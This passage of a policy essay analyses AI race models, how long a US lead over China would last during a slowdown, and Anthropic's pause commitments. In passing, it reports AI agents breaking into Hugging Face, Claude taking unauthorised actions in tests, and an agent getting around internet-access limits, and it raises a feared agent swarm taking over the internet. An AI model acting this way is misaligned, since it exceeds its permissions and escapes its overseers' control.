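|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 1.6 | Below 0.8 | Both race (preemption) |
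| None | 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Both pause or both race (trust) |
| None | Above 8.9 | Above 5.9 | Both pause (safe harmony) |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Below 0.6 | Both race (preemption) |
| 0.2 | 1.4 to 3.6 | 0.6 to 2.2 | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races (subversion) |
| 0.2 | Above 3.6 | Above 2.2 | Both pause (safe harmony) |

When the winner's advantage, W, falls from 1 to 0.7, the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, and every threshold for C falls. Each threshold is a constant multiplied by W, minus 1, so the value of C + 1 at each threshold falls by 30 percent. If losing were almost fully recoverable, with W at 0.1, two equally capable states would pause however small C was, because the risk of destroying the prize by racing would be enough to deter them.

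A clear gap removes the trust problem in this example, because the frontrunner will pause whatever the laggard does once C exceeds 1.4. Whether a moratorium holds then depends entirely on the laggard. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a more optimistic picture of laggards. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Subversion therefore seems to be a danger mainly when the two states are serious enemies and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance.

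More uncertainty also makes pausing easier. At equal capability and with W at 1, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But somebody always builds it in the model, so σ measures how much luck, rather than capability, decides the winner. The more luck matters, the less a state gains by cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is decisive.

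The 15 percent risk is a judgement based on surveys of experts. The model assumes that riskier racing is also faster, so raising the risk to 30 percent doubles the speed boost too, and the C at which a state would pause against an equally capable racing rival rises from 8.9 to about 21. Extra risk without extra speed would instead make racing less attractive, so anyone using the model for a real decision should estimate the risk and the speed boost separately.

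Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as high, so a moratorium may be closer than people think. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This shows growing concern, but the thresholds depend on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning. A government that has come to see AI as more powerful may have raised its estimates of both.

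### When a pause lets safety catch up

In the two models so far, waiting doesn't make AI any safer. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets safety improve over time. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than racing. There is no danger as long as both firms' capabilities stay at or below the threshold. If either firm's capability exceeds it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk typically grows with the more capable firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

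A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are:

- Two equally capable firms below the safety threshold race up to it, then advance at the same speed as safety.
- Two equally capable firms above the threshold pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far above it that the wait isn't worthwhile. In that case they race.
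- A firm that is behind races to catch up.
- A firm that is ahead may race on for a while, but then slows down and lets safety or its rival catch up. It does this only if the lead it gives up is worth less than the safety it gains.

To see when pacing is better for both, suppose they are level and exactly at the safety threshold. If they race, their profits grow at rate α − β. If they pace, profits grow at g(α − β). Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate but exposes both firms to disaster. Joint pacing beats joint racing if the risk of disaster from racing is at least as large as the extra growth:

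effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the real risk, which may rise as the firms move further from safety. If the effective hazard is below a certain cutoff, no agreement to pace can sustain itself, because each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Racing stops being an equilibrium only at a higher cutoff. If a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm loses profits to that rival whether or not it slows down. Slowing down means giving up growth of (1 − g)α in its own profits, so the firm has reason to do so only if the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

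Suppose a firm's profits rise by 30 percent a year from its own full-speed research and fall by 20 percent a year from its rival's, and that safety advances at half full speed. The lower cutoff is then 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2), or 5 percent a year, and the upper cutoff is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent. If racing carries a 3 percent yearly risk of disaster, both firms will race. At 20 percent, both firms will pace. At 10 percent, both would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

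The range in which the outcome depends on expectations is (1 − g)β wide, so it is wider when a rival's progress does more damage. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety research advanced at 90 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would be 1 and 3 percent a year.

In the middle range, the leader can lose very little by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up and both then race, compared with 0.3448 if it never slows down. Pausing would lower its payoff by only 1.5 percent, but the firm still refuses because it would give up its lead for only a short period of safety. It would slow down if it expected the rival to pace after catching up.

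Starting late makes pacing harder. Systems above the safety threshold remain dangerous during a pause, and the further above it they are, the longer the firms have to wait. If safety is far enough behind, the leader races forever even under the pacing strategy. A laboratory that waits until the danger is obvious may therefore find that slowing down is no longer in its interest.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits. If they also counted the harm to everybody else, they would pace at lower levels of risk. A government presumably counts some of that harm, but it may also lose more than profits if its rival gets ahead.

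### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh model the months that laboratories keep their best models in-house as a delay L between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that is supposed to be pacing can race for the whole delay before its rival finds out, building a lead of L × (1 − g). The rival can then race too, but since neither can exceed full speed, it never closes the gap while the cheater keeps racing.

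In the middle range of risk, firms will pace only if they expect cheating to trigger a race soon enough to make it unprofitable. There is a longest delay at which this works. With the same growth rates as before, a discount rate of 15 percent and a constant risk whenever a firm is above the safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | Longest delay at which firms still pace |
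|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 5.5% | About 6 months |
| 6% | About 1 year |
| 10% | Almost 6 years |
| 15% or more | Any delay |

Laboratories keep models to themselves for a few months. In this example, that delay would matter only if the risk was barely high enough to make pacing attractive. A state that could hide a programme for years would be a bigger problem. The more dangerous both firms think racing is, the less they need to see of each other, because fear of disaster holds them back even without the threat of retaliation. But joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay, because each firm will race if it expects the other to.

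Slow detection is even more harmful if a pause is permanent. In a companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never start again. If firms see each other stop immediately, they always stop before the danger outweighs what a lone firm would gain by continuing. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped couldn't count on its rival noticing and stopping in time.

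Distrust has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that the rival is a reckless type that never stops, and consider a case where two rational firms would both prefer to stop at once. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be reckless, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection doesn't always help. A firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops early.

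Fudenberg and Koh's results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues, for whom ignorance is safest, because the models differ in what a firm can do with information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that learns how close its rival is can only adjust its precautions before a single race. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can watch its rival's behaviour and respond, so it can reward restraint. A leader that wants a joint pause therefore benefits most from prompt evidence that its rival has slowed down or sped up. Precise figures on the gap between them may be less useful, and can do harm if the race turns out to be close.

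### What happens if a brittle lead can become entrenched

None of these models lets the durability of a lead change during the race. Armstrong et al. and Roussel et al. fix the value of winning at the start. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a follower can always catch up with a leader that pauses, while in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never recover lost ground. Governments worry most about a lead that rivals can close today but not after some threshold, such as the point at which AI takes over AI research.

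In the break-even example, the C needed to justify a pause depends on how close the leader is to the threshold. Long before the threshold, a lost lead is probably recoverable, so pausing is worthwhile if C exceeds 0.76. Just before the threshold, C has to exceed 3.64, because a rival that gets ahead might cross first and stay ahead. If the leader crosses the threshold and its lead becomes permanent, it can no longer be lost, so pausing is worthwhile for any C. Since pausing is hardest to justify just before the threshold and would be easiest after it, the leader will be tempted to promise to pause later.

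Pausing just before the threshold may also bring the largest safety gain. To be as attractive as the early pause, it would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by about 24 percentage points instead of 5. A reduction that large is conceivable in the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which assumes an 18-month takeoff where racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and three quarters of the accumulated hazard falls in the last three months. Nobody has measured anything like these numbers, but if they were roughly right, a leader would have strong reasons both to pause late and to fear doing so.

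Crossing a threshold could also end a moratorium that both sides joined freely. Suppose the capability gap in Roussel and colleagues' model is 0.2 and C is 3. While the winner's advantage, W, is 0.7, both states prefer to pause. If W rises to 1 because losing has become permanent, the frontrunner still prefers to pause but the laggard now prefers to race, even though both are as cautious and as afraid of a catastrophe as before. A moratorium that starts early could therefore fail later unless something else changes for the laggard. A guaranteed share of the benefits, for example, would lower W again.

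In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the leader slows down and lets its rival draw level because it gives up only some profit. If it were near a threshold that would make its lead permanent, it would probably refuse. Two firms that were already level would still approach the threshold while pacing, only more slowly. Suppose the threshold is three years of full-speed research away, the firms pace at half speed, and each can hide six months of progress. After five years, the threshold is only six months of full-speed research away, and either firm could cross it before the other noticed that it had sped up.

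From then on, the threat of retaliation no longer deters cheating, because retaliation would come too late. At a yearly risk of 6 percent, a six-month sprint has about a 3 percent chance of ending in disaster, which is a small risk to take for a permanent win. The problem could also start earlier. If both firms can see that pacing will break down in year five, each has a reason to speed up in year four, before the other does. A delay in detection that is harmless while leads are brittle can therefore become intolerable as the threshold approaches, even if neither firm has cheated so far.

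A high enough risk of disaster would still deter the firms, but it would have to be higher than Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs suggest, since those are based on a gradual gain in profits rather than a permanent victory. Uncertainty about the threshold might make firms more or less likely to pause. A firm that doesn't know which sprint would be decisive has less reason to risk any particular one, but it also can't tell when it has become unsafe to trust its rival.

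A leader that is overtaken during a pause can sometimes regain the lead. In one scenario in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly advances and overtakes it. After restarting, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody left to copy and its own research is much slower. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can do something irreversible while it is ahead. For an actual pause, a leader would need to estimate how far the follower could get before the leader restarted, and whether that was likely to be far enough to do something irreversible.

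## Estimating how long a leader can slow down before it is overtaken

In January 2026, Dario Amodei said the United States couldn't slow down AI development because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology "at a similar pace" (Observer, *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration*, 2026). By September he wanted American companies to slow down, but only within limits. In a passage that Qian quotes, he wrote that if they slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

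*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other is the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

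He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about today's risks. Current models are worth studying, and he believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access an employee has, so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help to do this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate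 with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

With a lead of about seven months, the United States would struggle to take an extra year or two without being overtaken. Whether it could depends on how fast China advances during the slowdown.

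### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is L months ahead. It slows down to a speed s while the follower moves at speed k, both as shares of their normal pace. The lag between the United States and China has been fairly steady, so it is reasonable to treat their normal paces as equal. The follower then gains k − s months on the leader every month, and the lead lasts

L / (k − s) months

If k is no greater than s, the lead never runs out. For a lead of seven months, the formula gives:

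| Leader's speed | Follower at full speed (k = 1) | Follower at three-quarters speed (k = 0.75) | Follower at half speed (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop (s = 0) | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| Half speed (s = 0.5) | 14 months | 28 months | No overtaking |
| Three-quarters speed (s = 0.75) | 28 months | No overtaking | No overtaking |

The lead, L, should be the time the follower would need, from today and at its normal pace, to reach what the leader has now. If American laboratories' unreleased models make their true lead over China nine months, they could stop completely for nine months, or run at half speed for 18, before China caught up at full speed. The lead also depends on the capability in question, an objection Bauschard (2026) raises against Amodei in *The Race to What?*. In hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute put open-weight models as little as four months behind,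 which would allow a full stop of four months or half speed for eight.

If China keeps going at full speed, the United States can delay its own progress by a total of seven months before China catches up. It could stop completely for seven months or run at half speed for 14. Amodei describes this case, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, reasons the same way. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts".

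The United States would have to run at half speed for two years to gain one extra year. It would stay ahead only if China ran at no more than about 79 percent of its normal pace. Gaining two extra years would take four years at half speed, and China would have to stay below about 65 percent. So the United States could gain Amodei's "year or two" and stay ahead only if China also slowed down or the U.S. lead were considerably larger.

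Milder measures use up very little of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes rules that would make the biggest companies disclose their safety policies and test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure, and calls these "relatively cheap asks". If such rules slowed American laboratories by 5 percent and China didn't slow down at all, a seven-month lead would last almost 12 years.

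### Whether the follower would slow down too

Amodei's limit treats China's speed as fixed, but he concedes in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He was writing about competition between companies, and Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* uses the concession to argue that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence. An American lead probably speeds up China too, since Chinese laboratories learn from American models. *America First* points out that laboratories which depend on American models may be able to keep up with them but not take the lead when progress in those models slows.

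China might also slow down by choice, but a leader shouldn't count on it. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, find that Chinese officials have pushed back on the idea, and that Chinese technology and policy experts are sceptical of it but don't reject it outright.

To see how much dependence could matter, suppose a share d of China's progress comes from American advances and the rest would continue without them. If the United States slows to speed s, China's speed becomes

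k = (1 − d) + d × s

If China slows by half as much as the United States does (d = 0.5), a full American stop would cut China to half speed, and the lead would last 14 months. If the United States instead slowed to half speed, China would slow to three-quarters speed, and the lead would last 28 months. The United States would gain 14 extra months, which is within the range Amodei hopes for.

Dependence alone can't prevent overtaking unless d is 1, meaning that Chinese progress would stop completely without American progress, and nobody claims it would. If America slowed to half speed, China would slow by as much only if it also lost computing power or agreed to slow down.

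Some evidence suggests that a follower's own research moves at about half the leader's pace. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. On that estimate, Chinese laboratories relying only on their own research would need 13 or 14 months to reach the American frontier if it stopped advancing. Parrack reaches a similar figure from compute. If an American laboratory's larger stock of chips makes its research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart's, the counterpart's own research runs at 53 percent of the American pace. Copying would have to supply the other 47 percent to keep the lag steady.

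This agreement is weaker than it looks, because both calculations depend on the uncertain compute ratios, and a much smaller role for copying also fits the data. A cautious estimate is therefore 7 to 14 months for a full stop and 14 to 28 months at half speed.

A short halt would probably be near the bottom of its range. If American laboratories stopped tomorrow, Chinese laboratories could still learn from models already on the market, and good copies have usually taken four to six months. If China kept up full speed for six months before slowing down as the formula predicts, and d were one half, American laboratories could stop for eight months instead of 14, because China would have closed most of the gap before it ran short of things to copy. They could run at half speed for 22 months instead of 28. Gradual pacing therefore benefits more from China's dependence than a sudden stop does.

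### Slower research or later releases

A law can't directly order a leader to move at half speed, though half speed is easy to write into a formula. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports the distinction between pacing and pausing, and thinks that pausing and then resuming in a worse position looks like a blunder. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to implement it. ChinaTalk's analysis is useful because it compares two policies that a government could plausibly adopt.

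One policy restricts what laboratories can use, for example by capping their research compute or limiting how much they use AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a sizable part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Capability depends on doublings of compute, so even a large cut shortens the lead by less than one might expect. According to Institute for Progress figures, halving American research compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months, and cutting it to a quarter would shorten the lead by six and a half.

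That arithmetic works only if the cap is a share of a growing total. A cap at a fixed amount of compute would become stricter every month as China added chips. If China's compute grew as fast as the world's has, it would double about every seven months, and the lead would shrink by a little over three months with each doubling. A seven-month lead would be gone after about 15 months, assuming both sides' algorithms improved equally fast.

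It is harder to estimate how much of its lead a laboratory would lose under limits on automated research. If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace on some tasks, as METR's estimate suggests, a laboratory that had to give up all AI help might fall to half its current speed on those tasks. Chinese laboratories could keep using AI in their own research, so the limits could shrink the lead faster as Chinese systems improved.

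The other policy lets laboratories keep building but requires them to test new models for longer before release. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. If American laboratories held each model for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would go about six months without new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore argues that release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it.

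Delaying releases would make the American lead look smaller than it is. If the true lead is nine months and labs hold models back for two, China appears seven months behind. If they held models back for eight months, China would at first appear only one month behind, and politicians who watched public rankings might demand an end to the policy while it was working.

ChinaTalk's reasoning seems right for distillation, which needs access to a released model. It is weaker for theft, since a spy can steal an unreleased model, and for ideas that researchers pass on in conversation. Release delays also do little about the danger that persuaded Amodei. A longer wait before release would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were still in testing. The policy would be more useful to a government that worries about criminals misusing public models than to one that worries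 about losing control inside the laboratory.

### The case that the United States can afford it

Parrack's version of pacing caps the compute that laboratories use for research. He accepts that pacing would improve safety and asks whether the United States could do it without too much risk to its national security. He concludes that it could, because he thinks the country's real advantage is a multiyear lead in compute rather than a lead of a few months in research.

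He argues that the United States could match China's research speed with a fraction of its compute. If the American compute advantage is 3.5 to 1, as he estimates, an American laboratory would need about 29 percent of its compute to do as much research as its Chinese counterpart. It could instead use 57 percent, twice what the counterpart uses, to do research about 1.4 times as fast, and put the remaining 43 percent into safety and security.

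But an American laboratory that slowed to China's research speed would see its lead shrink. If American laboratories already do research 1.9 times as fast but the lag is steady, Chinese laboratories must be making up the difference somehow, presumably by copying, and they would keep gaining until they had little left to copy. Parrack's argument therefore supports the claim that the United States could hold its own near parity better than it supports the claim that the United States could keep a seven-month lead.

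One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute in a way that American companies can't. He estimates that if China put half of its compute into research, each leading American laboratory could match that with a small fraction of its own. But the fraction may not be so small, because a laboratory with a fifth of American compute would need 28 percent of its own, and one with a tenth would need 56 percent.

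Pooling could also raise China's speed above its normal pace. If it doubled the compute behind China's best project, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, then k would be about 1.4. A full stop could then last five months instead of seven, and half speed could last less than eight months instead of 14. The American government could respond by letting its own companies work together, but Amodei's second step already depends on legal changes of that kind.

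Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down. They already have gaps. Chinese companies get about two-fifths of their AI compute by renting it through the cloud, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, an interview about the US export rule of November 2026. The rule caps this renting, requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and restricts the manufacture of Chinese-designed chips at foreign factories such as TSMC's.

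If the rule cut off all of China's rented compute, China would have 60 percent of its current compute, and by the same square-root relationship its research would run at about 77 percent of normal speed. With the United States at half speed, a seven-month lead would then last about 26 months, even if China's copying continued unhindered. If the controls collapsed and China's compute doubled, the lead would last less than eight months. Export policy could therefore change the safe length of a slowdown by a factor of three or more.

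The rule is unlikely to remove all the rented compute. One possibility raised in ChinaTalk's interview is that Chinese companies will rent from data centres in Northern Virginia instead of Malaysia, because the rule doesn't apply inside the US. Another question in the interview is whether Trump will keep the controls if Beijing pushes him to loosen them. If he loosened them, there would still be some warning, because companies need time to ship and install chips.

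The remaining objection is that the United States might accidentally lose its lead and let China pull ahead. Parrack partly answers this by pointing out that the United States could still deploy far more AI if the two countries' models were equally good. It could put several AI defenders against every AI attacker and still outnumber China elsewhere.

This is reassuring if American and Chinese models are equally capable, but less so if the American ones fall behind. Running more copies of a weaker model can make up for its lower quality in work that divides into many small tasks. It may not help much when the model can't do a task at all, as was the case for Kimi K3 on the hardest hacking tasks in the British and American government tests. A small Chinese lead might therefore matter a lot in cyber operations even if the United States had far more compute.

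### Costs and savings outside the formula

Parrack also argues that pacing may reduce overall speed very little, because laboratories that work at full speed lose time to accidents. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A laboratory that loses two months a year this way averages 83 percent of full speed, so it could slow down by a sixth without falling behind, provided the slower pace prevented the accidents.

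Avoiding setbacks probably saves less time for the country than for the laboratory. If OpenAI stops, Anthropic or Google can still advance the American frontier. Setbacks slow the whole frontier only if they hit several laboratories at once or if one accident leads the government to stop them all. The risk of a government stop may be the best reason to count avoided setbacks, since a government reacting to a disaster is unlikely to choose the pace carefully.

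Lost revenue counts against slowing down. ChinaTalk expects American laboratories to lose sales in a slowdown but doubts that those sales would necessarily go to Chinese competitors. This doubt is more convincing if every American laboratory slows down together, because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its American rivals first. Lower revenue could also shorten the lead later, because laboratories depend on investors to pay for most of their chips, and investors who expect slower growth may pay for fewer.

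A leader's ability to recover depends largely on what happens to those chips. Suppose the United States stops for a year and ends up five months behind. If its laboratories kept installing chips and still have 3.5 times the compute of their Chinese counterparts, Parrack's estimate implies that they would do research 1.9 times as fast, so they would catch up in five or six months. If they had bought no chips during that year while Chinese compute grew 3.3-fold, the ratio would have fallen almost to 1 and they would have no such speed advantage.

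Compute that accumulates during a pause makes a temporary loss of the lead less frightening, but it also weakens the case for pausing. A laboratory that restarts with a year's worth of new chips may advance faster than it did before the pause, leaving safety researchers little time to study each new system. Slower, continuous progress would give them more models to examine along the way.

Hidden projects can make the estimates of both L and k wrong. If China secretly had a model three months ahead of its best public one, the real lead would be four months rather than seven, and China would catch up after four months of a full American stop. If secret Chinese research continued at full speed while public research slowed to three-quarters, the United States could run at half speed for 14 months before China caught up, rather than the 28 months suggested by public evidence. Embedded evaluators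 could check whether American laboratories are pacing, but under Amodei's first step nobody would check China.

### Finding out how fast the follower would go

The follower's speed, k, matters most, because the leader chooses its own speed, s, and can measure its lead, L, at least roughly. Raising L from seven months to nine lets any slowdown last 29 percent longer. With a seven-month lead and the leader at half speed, lowering k from 1 to 0.75 doubles the time before the leader is overtaken from 14 months to 28, and lowering k to 0.6 extends it to 70 months. When k is close to s, small errors in either speed change the estimate greatly, so a plan that depends on the two being close is a bad one.

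A leader can estimate an upper limit on k by starting at 1 and asking what could push China above its normal pace. The most obvious possibility is more chips. Qian doubts that China's talent, electricity or data would matter within the time a slowdown is likely to last. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. If Qian is right, the main thing to track is how many chips China can buy, rent, smuggle or make. A leader that expects China's research compute to reach twice what normal growth would produce should assume a k of about 1.4.

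A lower limit needs evidence about how Chinese laboratories progress without American help. ByteDance's ban on distillation, if the company keeps to it, and the new safeguards against distillation both offer comparisons. The safeguards' effect is hard to separate from that of the tighter chip rules, but this matters less here because a leader needs to know the combined effect, as long as both measures stay in place. If the safeguards work, though, the remaining Chinese progress will depend less on American models, so a later American slowdown would slow it less.

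The leader could also slow down a little and watch what happens, but this test would use up some of its lead. After six months at half speed, a seven-month lead would shrink to four months if k was 1 and to five and a half if k was 0.75. The margin of error on Kimi K3's score was equivalent to almost four months of frontier progress, so one new Chinese model would not show which value of k was right. After a year the two cases would be easier to tell apart, but the lead would be down to four months if k was 0.75 and only one month if k was 1.

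Testing many Chinese models on private questions would shorten the wait, and so would good counts of Chinese chips. Until such evidence exists, a leader that is seven months ahead should assume that the follower will continue at full speed. It should therefore plan to stop for at most seven months or run at half speed for at most 14, and for less time if Chinese compute is growing unusually fast.

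## Setting the terms of a pause to fit the kind of lead

Two leaders that are each seven months ahead may need different pauses if one is losing its discoveries to thieves and the other owns most of the world's advanced chips. Each should choose terms that protect what its lead depends on.

### If the lead leaks

A leader whose models keep leaking to rivals should secure its laboratories before it slows down. As long as a rival can steal the latest model, the leader's caution achieves little, because a less careful organisation may soon be running the same system. Better security is useful even if no pause follows, and the leader can introduce it without anyone else's consent.

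Anthropic combined a pause with security work in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

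Security doesn't stop rivals from hiring researchers, reaching the same ideas independently or distilling a model the leader sells. If rivals still copy advances within the usual four to six months, security isn't protecting much of the lead. An earlier and clearer warning would be a rival's model that reproduces methods the leader has never released, because distillation couldn't explain the match.

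A joint slowdown makes more sense when ideas leak in ways that security can't stop. American laboratories are only a few months apart and often overtake each other, so they could slow down together without any of them losing its position. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at an OpenAI staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories.

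A joint slowdown fails if a member secretly continues or an outsider catches up. A model developed faster than agreed could stay hidden for months, so the first sign of cheating might be a member restricting what its outside evaluators can see.

### If the lead rests on compute

A leader with far more chips than its rival can slow down alone for a while, because it keeps its chips. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down threatens the American lead less than many people think, and that the United States could therefore regulate its laboratories without an agreement with China.

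The limits should leave room for error. The uncertainty about a single Chinese model's score can equal almost four months of progress, so a cautious leader might keep four months of its seven-month lead in reserve. If China continued at full speed, the leader could then stop for three months instead of seven, or run at half speed for six months instead of fourteen.

This approach fails if the rival gets more chips. In November, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but he warned that China would then make its own. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) also describes a split in his cabinet: the commerce secretary favours chip sales, while the treasury secretary is more hawkish. A slowdown that relies on export controls therefore depends on the more hawkish side continuing to prevail.

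The first signs of failure would be new export licences, large rental contracts or a jump in Chinese chip production. These should appear months before a stronger Chinese model, so the leader could speed up while it was still ahead.

### If the lead may soon feed on itself

A leader close to the point where AI takes over AI research has the most to lose by pausing alone. If both sides pause before that point, the gap stays small enough for the follower to close later. But each side has to be able to verify that the other has paused, and the follower needs a reason to accept still being behind when the pause ends.

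One such reason is a guaranteed share of the gains. Roussel and colleagues' model gives a rough estimate of how large that share would have to be. In their case of a clear capability gap, where the winner would otherwise take everything, a follower that considers losing control of superintelligence three times as bad as a safe win is good would pause if the loser were guaranteed about an eighth of the winner's gains. A follower that considers losing control only twice as bad would need the guarantee to be about a third.

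The follower also has to believe the promise, and this may be the hardest part of a mutual halt to negotiate. As in Powell's account of preventive war, a leader that becomes dominant could break its promise. The leader could hand over something in advance that it can't take back, such as chips or a model's weights, but these would strengthen the follower and shorten the lead. The leader would lose little by giving away an older model, but the follower could probably match that model within months, so it would be a weak guarantee.

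The halt could also fail if one side cheats, or if either side starts to believe the other could cross the threshold before anyone noticed. The earliest warning would probably be a gap in information, such as a refused inspection or chips that nobody can account for.

### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures, whatever its competitors did. The company could always revise this promise, and it did so in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes the requirement to pause depend partly on whether the company is ahead.

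The lead condition applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic's working test is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. When the condition applies, Anthropic would require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has that argument, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

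Under another commitment, if every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic would delay until it had matched their precautions. Neither commitment requires Anthropic to wait if a competitor is close behind and careless, which is the situation a race is most likely to produce.

Anthropic says it changed the policy because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another of its reasons. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

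PC Gamer presented the change as the end of Anthropic's core commitment to pause. That seems fair for a close race. Laboratories hide their best models for months, so Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that nobody was close behind. The clause also lets Anthropic decide how many months count as a "significant" lead. If the company was four months ahead and considered two months significant, it could resume after about two months, even if it had not contained the risk.

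The new policy also creates a perverse incentive, because a company that wants to continue can now underestimate its lead instead of its model. The clause ignores durability too, treating a two-month lead that will soon disappear the same as one that is about to compound, although the case for a pause is quite different in each.

Anthropic has kept an appendix on competitors in later versions of its scaling policy, including *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

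### What the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced two pauses in 2026, all of them partial:

| Company and month announced | What stopped | For how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments, outside cyber tests and work on new product features | Several weeks for the training environments | Unauthorised actions by Claude during tests |
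| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear whether it had ended by the end of November | An agent that got around limits on internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Early training of its next model, and general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for the training | No incident, according to Amodei |

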